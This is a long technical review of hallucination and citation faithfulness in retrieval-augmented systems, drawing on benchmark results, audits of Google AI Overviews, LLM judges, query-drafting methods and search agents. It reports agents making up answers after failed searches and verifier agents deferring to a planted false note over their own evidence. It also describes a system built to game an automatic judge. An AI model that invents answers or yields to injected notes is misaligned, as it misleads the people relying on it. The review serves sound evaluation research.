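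In November 2025 Vectara switched to a set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and the rates rose sharply. About half the set was difficult material such as technical manuals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. Rates were higher for complex articles and tended to rise with length. This may be partly because the prompt allows a summary of up to a fifth of the article's length, and a longer summary has more claims that could be unsupported, as in the ten-claim example.

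These numbers depend on the detector's accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested HHEM and its competitors on four human-labeled datasets. Most of the team worked at Vectara at the time, so the criticism of HHEM doesn't come from a rival. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. Guessing gives 50%. No existing detector averaged more than 78%, and the open version of HHEM averaged 66% on whole summaries. With errors that large, the order of the top models on the old leaderboard means very little.

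One of the four datasets, FaithBench, is deliberately difficult. It has ten model-written summaries for each of 75 articles, chosen because detectors often disagreed about them. Tamber and colleagues used its labels to build a better judge, FaithJudge. Before assessing a summary, the judge model reads other summaries of the same article on which people have marked the errors. With o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84%. The judge still passed 74 of the 396 summaries in which people had marked unwanted errors, and it flagged 27 of the 203 that people considered faithful.

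FaithBench also has a separate label, "benign", for statements that are true but absent from the article. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 summaries in this group and passed the other 50. So the best available judge was inconsistent about whether a true statement without a source is an error, and researchers disagree about this too.

The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from a leaderboard built on this judge, ranging from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B. o3-mini-high scored 0.8% on Vectara's old leaderboard but 12.5% on this one, which uses harder articles, a different judge, and tasks that include answering questions and describing structured data. Neither number is the model's overall hallucination rate.

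### Hard questions with web search

Most people use these systems to ask questions, often several in a row. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The test is deliberately hard; half of the research questions, for instance, come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. After each of the first two answers, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question. Every prompt outside coding includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

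A separate pipeline extracts individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. For each claim, it checks whether the cited source exists with the right details and whether it contains what the model attributes to it. A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. In one example from the paper, a model cited SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, for "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference is real and correct, but the SimpleQA paper stresses that its answers should not change over time, which a reader who only checks that the link works would miss.

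The table gives hallucination rates in percent for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways. The first three rows show rates per claim, and the coding row shows the share of responses with at least one invented package, import or function call.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
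| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Searching lowered the average for Claude from about 60% to 30%, but that average mixes two units, and the effect of search varied by subject and model. On legal questions, search helped Claude somewhat and GPT-5.2 not at all. In coding, it helped GPT-5.2 a lot, while Claude did slightly worse with it.

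Search was much better at preventing invented references than at making models report real ones correctly. On the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they retrieved, so a model could describe a paper in detail without having read it. They also think the two models differed partly because they chose different sources, with GPT-5.2 retrieving more research papers and Claude more encyclopedic pages.

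Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next. Outside coding, error rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. A test with only one question per conversation would miss this.

Fan and colleagues checked the judge's accuracy by comparing its decisions with those of two people who annotated about 120 claims from ten responses. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content decisions, while the two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions. All ten responses came from the research domain, so the judge may be more or less accurate on law.

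Agents that search many times and write long reports fail in the same two ways. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, with 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search product Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two benchmarks used different tasks and scoring rules, so the lower scores on the second are not evidence of a decline.

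### Legal research products

Products for professionals also hallucinate, even though they search a curated collection instead of the open web. The main evidence is *Hallucination-free?*, a 2025 paper by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford on the 2024 versions of tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a hallucination, depending on the product. The researchers counted an answer if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it, so these per-answer rates combine factual errors with unsupported claims.

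Those figures are out of date because the products and the models behind them have changed. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from the Stanford set and found that general-purpose models with web search got 33% to 36% of their claims wrong. These rates can't be compared with the Stanford range, although they look similar to its upper end, because Fan and colleagues measured errors per claim over three turns, while the Stanford study measured them per answer.

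### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are probably seen by more people than any other output of a RAG system. Google reports over two billion users a month. The company says overviews generally don't hallucinate the way other language models might, because they draw on top web results. Three audits from 2026 tested this claim and found very different rates.

In the largest study, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 queries from its own list of trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, each from a browser with no history. Google showed an AI overview for 13.7% of the queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Grok 4.1 Fast, a language model from xAI, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the full text of every page its overview cited.

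It found clear support for 84.6% of the claims and looser support for another 4.4%. The remaining 11.0% fell into three groups:

- Omitted (7.0%): no cited page mentions the claim. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were on sale at AXS, and none of its sources mentioned AXS.
- Incorrect (2.7%): a cited page contradicts the claim. One overview had the Artemis II spacecraft orbiting the Moon, although a source explained that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
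- Ambiguous (1.4%): the cited pages contradict each other, for example about the year a film came out.

The typical error is therefore to add information that isn't in the source, as in the summaries with extra facts about the Boeing 717. Contradicting the source is rarer. A reader can't detect either kind of error from the overview alone.

The 11.0% rate could be too high. Xu and colleagues did not read cited pages on social media or video sites, and many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one. If those pages supported every such claim, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Also, only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly because the weather forecast pages had changed before the crawler read them.

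The estimate could also be too low. Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. Grok was too lenient toward the overview in the other two, one of which was among the 20 "clear" verdicts. One error in 20 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. Because clear verdicts make up most of the total, even a small share of wrongly lenient ones would mean the true overall rate is noticeably higher. Grok also missed about a sixth of the facts when it split the overviews into claims, and nobody knows how many of those were supported.

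The sample leans toward topics in the news. Half of the queries were about sports, and only 74 overviews were about health. When a query produced a Google overview on two different days, the text was identical in 0.06% of cases and the set of cited pages was identical in 0.24%.

Xu and colleagues also found that 29.8% of the sites that overviews cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, based on ratings by experts and the public, cited sites averaged 0.73 and first-page results 0.61. Much of this gap reflects social media and video sites, which supplied 49.9% of the first-page links and 14.2% of the citations. When compared with only the first three results, which people are most likely to read, the overviews' sources scored slightly lower (0.736 versus 0.753).

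Xu and colleagues say that how good the sources are is largely independent of how well they support the claims, so choosing better pages wouldn't by itself make the overviews more faithful. That is plausible, given how often models add unsupported claims even when the documents are good, but the paper gives no figure for it.

At least 50.6% of the cited pages carried display ads, which earn publishers nothing if the reader stops at the overview. Google's own search ads appeared on 2.2% of the search results pages with an overview, and never inside the overview. That share is presumably higher for shopping queries, but the sample had few of them. Xu and colleagues did not measure lost traffic.

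### Two audits with much worse results

For the *New York Times*, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested overviews on the SimpleQA questions. It used GPT-5 to check whether each answer was right and its own detector, HallOumi++, to check whether the sources supported each claim. In early 2026, when Gemini 3 generated the overviews, about 91% contained the right answer, but the sources supported only 67% of the claims. Just 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported.

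Oumi had run the same test in late 2025, when Gemini 2 was writing the overviews. Accuracy improved with the newer model, but The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers that readers couldn't verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Google replied that the study had "serious holes", and a spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi answered that Gemini models score within about three points of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version. This addresses the mistakes but not the objection that the questions are unusual.

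A bigger issue is that Oumi checked claims against less text than Xu and colleagues, who used whole pages. Many citations in an overview link to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi used only those passages, the page titles and the addresses. If a claim's support appeared elsewhere on the page, Oumi would count the claim as unsupported, but Xu and colleagues would not. Oumi acknowledges that Google may give the model more text than the links show.

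In the most recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations with physician-written grading criteria, between September 16 and 18, 2026. AI overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. An open version of Oumi's detector, HallOumi, found support for 47.1% of the cited statements that it could check. Correcting for the detector's errors raises the estimate to 56.7%. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without any citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

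Overviews cited nothing for 6.4% of low-risk questions and 17.6% of high-risk ones. Overviews without citations were less common, and less concentrated in high-risk questions, when Agnoli and colleagues looked only at single questions of 44 words or fewer.

The three audits compare as follows:

| | Trending searches | SimpleQA questions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the overviews | March–April 2026 | Early 2026 | September 2026 |
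| Text that could support a claim | Full text of all cited pages | Linked passages | Pages cited for the statement |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi++ | HallOumi |
| Claims with support | 89.0% | 67% | 47.1%, or 56.7% corrected |

The disagreement is largest on health, where Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims, their best result for any topic. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their harder questions and different judge explain the gap. Difficulty can't explain much of it, because in their own data support fell only from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex. The judge's strictness explains some of it, but people who checked 100 of the statements by hand found support for only 67, so a substantial difference remains. The rule about which pages count and the small number of health overviews in the earlier study may account for part of that difference.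 Running both methods on the same overviews would show how much each factor contributes and wouldn't be expensive.

### Does an unsupported claim tend to be false?

These rates would matter less if unsupported claims were almost always true. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' criteria and found no relationship between accuracy and the share of supported statements (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, about the same as the 39.2% earned by those with citations.

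One explanation is that Gemini answers largely from what it learned in training and the system attaches citations afterward. Another is that the cited pages are outdated or contested. Telling these apart would require the same model's answers without retrieval, which the study doesn't have.

In contrast, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that claims no retrieved page supported were less factual than claims with support. The two findings are compatible because this study compares individual claims, while the other compares whole answers. Omissions also accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the health overviews lost, and checking citations can't detect omissions. The comparison of claims is more relevant to a reader deciding whether to trust a particular sentence, so checking the source is probably still worthwhile.

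In 2,065 cases, the physicians had named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful statements to avoid, and the overviews made at least one of them in 22.2% of those cases. However, 94.9% of the overviews for emergency questions advised seeking care with appropriate urgency.

Agnoli and colleagues also found that the overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results, and that they cited more commercial health sites and fewer academic and government sites. The cited pages scored slightly lower on four of six quality criteria. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that the overviews' advantage in credibility disappears when they are compared with the highest-ranked results.

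### Answers about the news

Tests of news answers define error differently again. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. The test measures whether a tool can identify a source, which is narrower than whether it can report one faithfully. It is still useful because each excerpt was easy to find with an ordinary Google search.

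In an October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. A BBC test published in February 2025 had found significant problems in 51%. "Significant problem" also covers missing context and opinion presented as fact, so the 45% includes much more than unsupported claims. The 31% is closer to a rate of unsupported claims, though it includes missing attributions as well as misleading ones. The products have changed a good deal since both tests.

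### How far can automatic judges be trusted?

Apart from the tests of legal tools and news answers, nearly all of these rates come from one model checking another's answers, because checking claims by hand is slow. The two annotators in the study by Fan and colleagues needed about ten hours for roughly 120 claims. At that speed, checking the 98,020 claims in the largest audit of AI Overviews would take more than 8,000 hours.

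An imperfect judge can still give a usable average if its error rates are known. Let $p$ be the share of statements that the judge passes, $s$ the share of truly supported statements that it passes, and $f$ the share of truly unsupported statements that it passes by mistake. The true share of supported statements is then

$$p_{\text{true}}=\frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

For example, in the data from Agnoli and colleagues, people checked 100 statements and judged 67 supported. HallOumi passed 51 of those 67, so $s\approx0.76$, and 3 of the other 33, so $f\approx0.09$. With $p=0.471$ for the full set, the formula gives a corrected rate of 56.7%. The 95% interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction relies on only 100 checked statements.

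The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on the checked sample and on everything else, which is often not the case. FaithJudge flagged 13% of the faithful summaries in FaithBench. If it did so everywhere, even a perfect model would get a hallucination rate of 13%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 6.3% on the leaderboard with the same judge. FaithJudge's false-alarm rate must therefore be lower on that model's output. A judge's published accuracy may be badly wrong for a company's own contracts or medical notes.

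*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) argues against using language models as judges. It cites a validation study in which scores from RAGAS, a popular toolkit for testing RAG systems, correlated with human ratings at only about 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. It also cites research that lists twelve biases in model judges, including a preference for longer answers and for a model's own output. Roig instead creates a database of invented facts, such as the parties and rents in a set of leases, and uses templates to generate documents from it. The right answer to each question, or the fact that it has none, is therefore known in advance, so a simple program can score the responses.

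Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses, tested 33 models this way. The best answered over 80% of the questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of documents and did significantly worse with more. Some models that were good at finding facts in the documents also made up facts that weren't there. Roig accepts that a good score on generated documents doesn't guarantee good results on real ones, and template leases are much tidier than a typical company archive. The method suits extraction questions with exact answers. It is much less suitable for long summaries, where the hard part is judging whether the documents support each claim.

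### No human baseline, and models that date quickly

None of these studies applied the same checks to text written by people. Journalists, doctors and law clerks also misread sources and cite pages that don't quite support their claims, and nobody knows how often HHEM or Grok would flag their work. Without that comparison, an 11% rate is a reason for readers to check important claims, but it doesn't show whether an AI Overview is less faithful than a hurried human summary of the same pages. Researchers could make the comparison cheaply by running the existing pipelines on human-written answers with citations.

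The results also go out of date quickly. The hard conversations used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, Vectara's published comparison used models from late 2025, and the largest audit of AI Overviews ended in April 2026. None of these studies included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. In the comparisons by Fan and colleagues, more capable models from the same developer generally hallucinated less, so there is reason to expect lower rates from the newest ones. But the larger models did worse than a small one on Vectara's summaries, and AI Overviews became more accurate but harder to verify after moving from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Operators therefore can't assume that an upgrade will reduce unsupported claims, and should measure both accuracy and support again after each model change.

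## How can a model's errors affect which documents are found?

The audits in the last section compared answers with the documents a system had found. In many systems, a language model also influences which documents are found by rewriting the query, reordering the results or deciding what to search for next. Checking an answer against these documents won't reveal what the search missed.

### Searching with an imagined answer

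A question and the page that answers it often don't look much alike. One popular remedy, which dates from 2023, is hypothetical document embeddings (HyDE). A language model drafts an imagined answer, and the system searches for real texts that resemble it. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, describe the calculation. A dense retriever $g$ turns the query $q$ and each of $N$ drafts $d_k$ into vectors, and the system searches with their average:

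$$v=\frac{1}{N+1}\Big(g(q)+\sum_{k=1}^{N}g(d_k)\Big)$$

With one draft, half of the search vector comes from text the model made up, and with eight drafts, the share rises to eight ninths. A related method, Query2doc, joins a draft to several copies of the query and searches with the combined text.

The system discards the drafts after the search, so a false statement in one can't reach the answer directly. The method assumes that a draft with mistakes still resembles pages on the right subject. It also needs an extra model call for every query. *Bridging the Question-Answer Gap in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes moving that work to the indexing stage, where a model writes likely questions for each passage in advance.

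### One false claim, searched four ways

In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) tested the effect of slanted drafts in a fact-checking system called HerO. In their version, Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model) writes short fact-checking articles about a claim, and the system searches with those drafts. Models then turn the retrieved passages into questions and answers and choose a verdict. Bakke and Heggelund changed only the instruction for the drafts, asking the model to support the claim, refute it or present a balanced view, and compared the results with those from the system's usual instruction.

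One false claim was that the US politician Matt Gaetz was part of a company that had to pay $75 million for hospice fraud. The claim stemmed from a lawsuit concerning VITAS, a hospice company that his father helped found and sold with his partners in 2004. His father was not a defendant. The most useful passage in the collection explained this connection.

| Instruction for the drafts | Companies in the published extracts | Most useful passage among the four shown? | Verdict |
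|---|---|---|---|
| Support the claim | Three, all wrong | No | Conflicting evidence |
| Refute the claim | None | Yes | Refuted (correct) |
| Balanced view | Two, both wrong | No | Refuted (correct) |
| Usual instruction | One, wrong | No | Not enough evidence |

All four searches found the same two passages about the lawsuit, but only the refuting drafts also retrieved the passage that settles the matter. The balanced drafts led to the right verdict too, but for a bad reason. The model concluded that the owners had sold the company before the fraud started, even though the passages it was given included allegations about the years before the sale.

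### Different evidence, similar verdicts

Bakke and Heggelund ran this comparison on 500 claims. They measured the overlap between two sets of retrieved documents, $A$ and $B$, with the Jaccard similarity:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard similarity between the sets of retrieved documents was 0.42 for supporting and refuting drafts, and 0.56 for refuting and balanced ones. The paper describes this as about half of the documents being unique to each perspective, which is a slight overstatement because the measure's denominator counts both sets together. If the sets are equally large, they share about 59% of their documents at a similarity of 0.42 and about 72% at 0.56. The sets still differ a lot, given how small the change in the prompt was.

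The verdicts changed much less. Supporting drafts raised the share of claims that the system labeled "supported" from 28.4% to 32.4% and lowered the share it labeled "refuted" by the same amount. The refuting and balanced drafts didn't shift any label's share by more than 0.8 percentage points.

These are net changes, though. If ten claims move from "supported" to "refuted" and ten others move the opposite way, the totals stay the same. The Gaetz claim received three different verdicts, so the totals probably understate how many verdicts changed.

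Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the system may rely on a few key passages, or that different passages may convey similar information. The model may also ignore the evidence. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) reports that models overrode relevant evidence in 28.4% of cases on medical questions, while the evidence itself failed in only 7.0%. But when Llama 3.1 judged the 500 claims without documents, it answered "not enough evidence" for 235 of them and agreed with the full system on only 31.2% of the claims. So the documents probably affected the verdicts, even if the exact selection often made little difference.

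The study is weak evidence that slanted searches are harmless. It tested one small model from 2024 in a system that had to choose among four labels. A written answer can reflect a one-sided selection of evidence much more than a choice of label can.

When asked to write in support of a claim, the drafting model refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims, including "5G causes COVID-19". When asked to refute the claims, it refused for two. A safety measure in the model can therefore unintentionally bias a search, and refusals may explain part of the difference in the retrieved documents.

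### Does an imagined answer help if the model doesn't know the real one?

Yoon and colleagues suspected that HyDE works mainly because models have already learned the answers to the test questions. They tried HyDE and Query2doc with seven models on three collections of claims, and both methods improved retrieval on average. They then had GPT-4o-mini check whether each model-written draft contained a sentence that followed from the evidence people had marked as correct. Between 27.6% and 83.5% of claims had such a draft, depending on the model, method and collection.

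The table shows results for two of the collections, FEVER (Wikipedia) and SciFact (abstracts of scientific papers), with GPT-4o-mini as the drafting model. Each figure is the percentage of the correct evidence that appeared in the top five results.

| | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever without drafts, all claims | 26.8 | 55.1 |
| HyDE, all claims | 37.3 | 61.2 |
| HyDE, draft contained correct evidence | 40.0 | 68.4 |
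| HyDE, draft did not | 23.4 | 50.8 |

When the draft lacked the evidence, HyDE did worse than the plain retriever's average. But that average covers all claims, and claims for which a model can't produce the evidence may be harder to search for with any method. Yoon and colleagues don't claim to have shown that leaked knowledge causes the gains.

*LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison, because it splits queries by whether the model could answer them and also measures the plain retriever on each group. Its main score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant pages appear near the top of the first ten results. On MS MARCO, a set of web queries, adding Query2doc with Llama 3 8B to BM25 raised the score by 4.0 points when the model could answer the query and lowered it by 1.1 when it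 couldn't. Plain BM25 scored 27.2 on the unfamiliar queries and 20.1 on the familiar ones, so the unfamiliar queries weren't harder to begin with.

Results varied a good deal by dataset and retriever. On Natural Questions, drafts raised BM25's score by 7.4 points even when the model lacked the knowledge to answer. With a dense retriever on MS MARCO, they lowered scores by 14.1 points on unfamiliar queries and 8.2 on familiar ones.

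Abe and colleagues think that names cause much of the harm to retrieval. A draft answer to a "who" or "what" question usually contains names, which retrievers weight heavily. In BM25, a name that appears nowhere in the collection adds nothing to any passage's score, so an invented name may be fairly harmless. A wrong name that belongs to a real person is worse, because it will match pages about that person. Drafts helped more reliably with "how" questions, which seldom depend on a name. Paraphrasing the question was also safer, presumably because the model can do it without knowing the answer.

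When a query is ambiguous because several people or places share a name, the model tends to write about the most popular one, and the search then misses the others. On a set of ambiguous queries with at least four possible meanings each, a dense retriever placed 72.8% of the relevant passages in its top 100. Adding model-written Query2doc drafts to the queries cut this by 25.5 percentage points.

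The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models contain more knowledge, so their drafts should contain errors less often. But people most need retrieval for information that no model saw in training, such as last week's news or a company's private files.

### Models that rank documents and judge relevance

Besides reranking results, language models can act as relevance judges, labeling passages as relevant or not so that developers can compare search systems. A judge doesn't help answer users' questions, but its labels can determine which retriever the operator installs. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Bing has used models for this alongside human experts since late 2022.

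Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an LLM judge favors AI-written text, as some dense retrievers do. They took 4,000 pairs of a query and a human-written passage, had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro grade both versions for relevance on a four-point scale. The rewritten passages received slightly more low grades, so there was no sign of a preference for them. The test covered only one rewriter and one judge, and its result assumes that rewriting didn't change the passages' relevance.

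The same judge did strongly favor rankings that other models had produced. Balog and colleagues compared several rerankers with an ideal ranking, which puts the same passages in the order of their human labels. These are the NDCG@10 scores, here from 0 to 1, on 43 queries from a 2019 search competition:

| Ranking | Scored with human labels | Scored with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
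| RankT5, a trained reranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing passages in pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Ideal order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Some of this reversal is built into the test, because the ideal ranking must come first when human labels decide the score and will score lower with any judge who disagrees with those labels. But disagreement alone doesn't explain why the model-based rankers scored higher. They probably did so because ranker and judge perform nearly the same task and make similar mistakes. This needn't be self-preference in the narrow sense, since RankT5 is built on a different model from the judge. The models may also have sometimes been right where the human assessors were wrong, which the study can't detect because it treats the human labels as the truth.

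The judge's labels also hid some differences between systems that were statistically significant with human labels, and made others look significant that weren't. Balog and colleagues describe an entry in a 2024 RAG competition that researchers designed to do well with an automatic judge. It ranked 5th with the judge's labels and 28th with human ones. They also warn that retrievers trained on a judge's labels could learn its mistakes, but their study didn't measure this. The Gemini models in the study are now several generations old.

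Another concern is that model-based rerankers might give some groups less visibility than others. Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026), in *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, tested six rerankers on Wikipedia articles, using attributes such as the gender of a biography's subject and the part of the world an article is about. Their fairness score compares the exposure that each group receives, with higher positions counting for more, to a target based on the relevant articles and the world's population:

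$$\text{AWRF}=1-d_{JS}(\text{exposure},\text{target})$$

Here $d_{JS}$ measures the distance between the two distributions, so a perfectly balanced ranking scores 1. BM25's ranking scored 0.336, and reranking changed this only to between 0.337 and 0.344, although most rerankers made the results much more relevant. Models that reason step by step before ranking were no better or worse than the rest. Having GPT-4o-mini turn keyword lists into natural queries also improved relevance but left fairness about the same.

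The rerankers seem to have passed on the imbalance in their input without adding to it. Fairness was 10–15% lower for the geography of an article's subject than for other attributes. The overall score barely changed even when nearly all the top results were relevant, so it may not be sensitive enough to detect small effects.

An earlier study did find that language models and other neural rankers favored queries associated with women and with Europe, according to the survey *The Scales of Justitia* (2025). That study also had models compare items in pairs, which may reveal slight preferences that disappear in an average over ten results. Both studies covered only rankings, so they don't show whether such differences affect the written answers.

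### When one search leads to the next

When an agent searches repeatedly, an invented conclusion from one step can become the starting point of the next search. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify a television network as one step of a longer question. The agent looked for NBC instead of CBS, ran the same futile search four times, and then made up an answer.

*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such agents, argues that this process can reinforce itself. A search based on an invented claim may return passages that appear to confirm it, making the model more confident. This is plausible, and HyDE deliberately works in a similar way, but the survey does not measure how often such reinforcement happens.

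In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often research agents base their planned actions on earlier hallucinations. They gave six agents, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, 100 questions chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations. They then split each agent's visible record into individual actions and claims. Among the five agents whose plans were visible, between 0.2% and 1.8% of planned actions were built on an earlier hallucination, which the researchers call relatively rare. By comparison, between 10% and 15% of the agents' claims had no support in anything they had retrieved.

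A small error rate per action can still affect many reports. If an agent took 50 actions per run and these errors were independent, rates of 0.2% to 1.8% would mean that roughly 10% to 60% of runs contained at least one such error. The errors probably cluster, which would lower those figures.

For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to later errors occurred in the first third of the run. Zhan and colleagues take this as a sign that early mistakes are especially damaging. They may be right, but an early error also has more steps after it, so errors that lead to others would be somewhat concentrated early in the run even if every error were equally likely to affect each later step.

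Agents also fail by losing track of what they are looking for. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) calls this "search drift", which includes fixing on the wrong person or thing, dropping part of the question, and searching again for known facts. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps, a strong agent was missing at least one necessary passage in 66–69% of its wrong answers. The share rose from 62% for two-step questions to 81% for four-step ones. Part of this rise is to be expected, since questions with more steps need more passages and any of them can be missing. The figures also don't separate drift that began with an invented claim from other kinds.

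The best evidence that a false belief can change a search comes from an experiment by Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They generated small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, so the models couldn't know the answers from training. Each agent could search and open documents up to eight times in total. In one version the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, and in another the user suggested nothing. The table shows how much the wrong suggestion lowered each model's accuracy, and how much it lowered the chance that the search returned any evidence against the suggestion, both in percentage points:

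| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in finding opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The two GPT models often did not find the opposing evidence, either because their queries followed the suggestion or because they stopped searching early. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku found it as often as before but still gave more wrong answers, so the extra errors came from which documents they opened or how they used them. The larger Claude models were essentially unaffected. The models differ too much for a single figure to describe agents in general.

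An invented intermediate claim comes from the model rather than the user, so its effect could be larger or smaller than these figures. The worlds are also far tidier than the web, where a wrong guess can lead to many more pages that seem to support it.

Making an agent look at more evidence doesn't reliably prevent errors. Some of the instructions Xiao and Yu tried made models open opposing documents more often, but their accuracy fell. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found something similar in agents that check other agents' work. A single false note attributed to an authority overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts, even though they had gathered decisive evidence. Some of these agents reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

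Failed searches can also make an agent more likely to stick with the same approach. When Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten fruitless steps, Qwen3-Next became 63.5 percentage points less likely to change its approach than after a neutral record of the same length. The difference was 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and smaller for most other models.

Xiao and Yu swapped two documents on the first page of search results so that the one supporting the wrong answer came first. The swap made nine of the ten models more likely to adopt that answer, by 7.6 to 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full without searching, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. A retriever's ranking mistakes therefore seem to do more harm when an agent chooses which documents to open, though the two tests also differed in how much text the models saw.

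## Do search models prefer text written by language models?

Search models can rank AI-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. This preference, called source bias, matters for RAG because even a slight one can decide which of two similar pages the generator receives and cites. Researchers first reported source bias in 2023 and have since revised their account of its cause and extent. It now appears to be a fairly modest bias that many retrievers, though not all neural ones, pick up from their training data.

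### Two versions of every passage

To compare texts that differed in author but not in content, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had Llama 2 rewrite the 5,183 abstracts in SciFact and about 110,000 Wikipedia passages (NQ320K). They used the prompt "Please rewrite the following text" and put both versions into one collection. Llama 2 was not given the search queries, so it couldn't tailor its rewrites to them. Each rewrite had the same relevance label as its original, so a retriever that ignored style should have ranked either version first about equally often.

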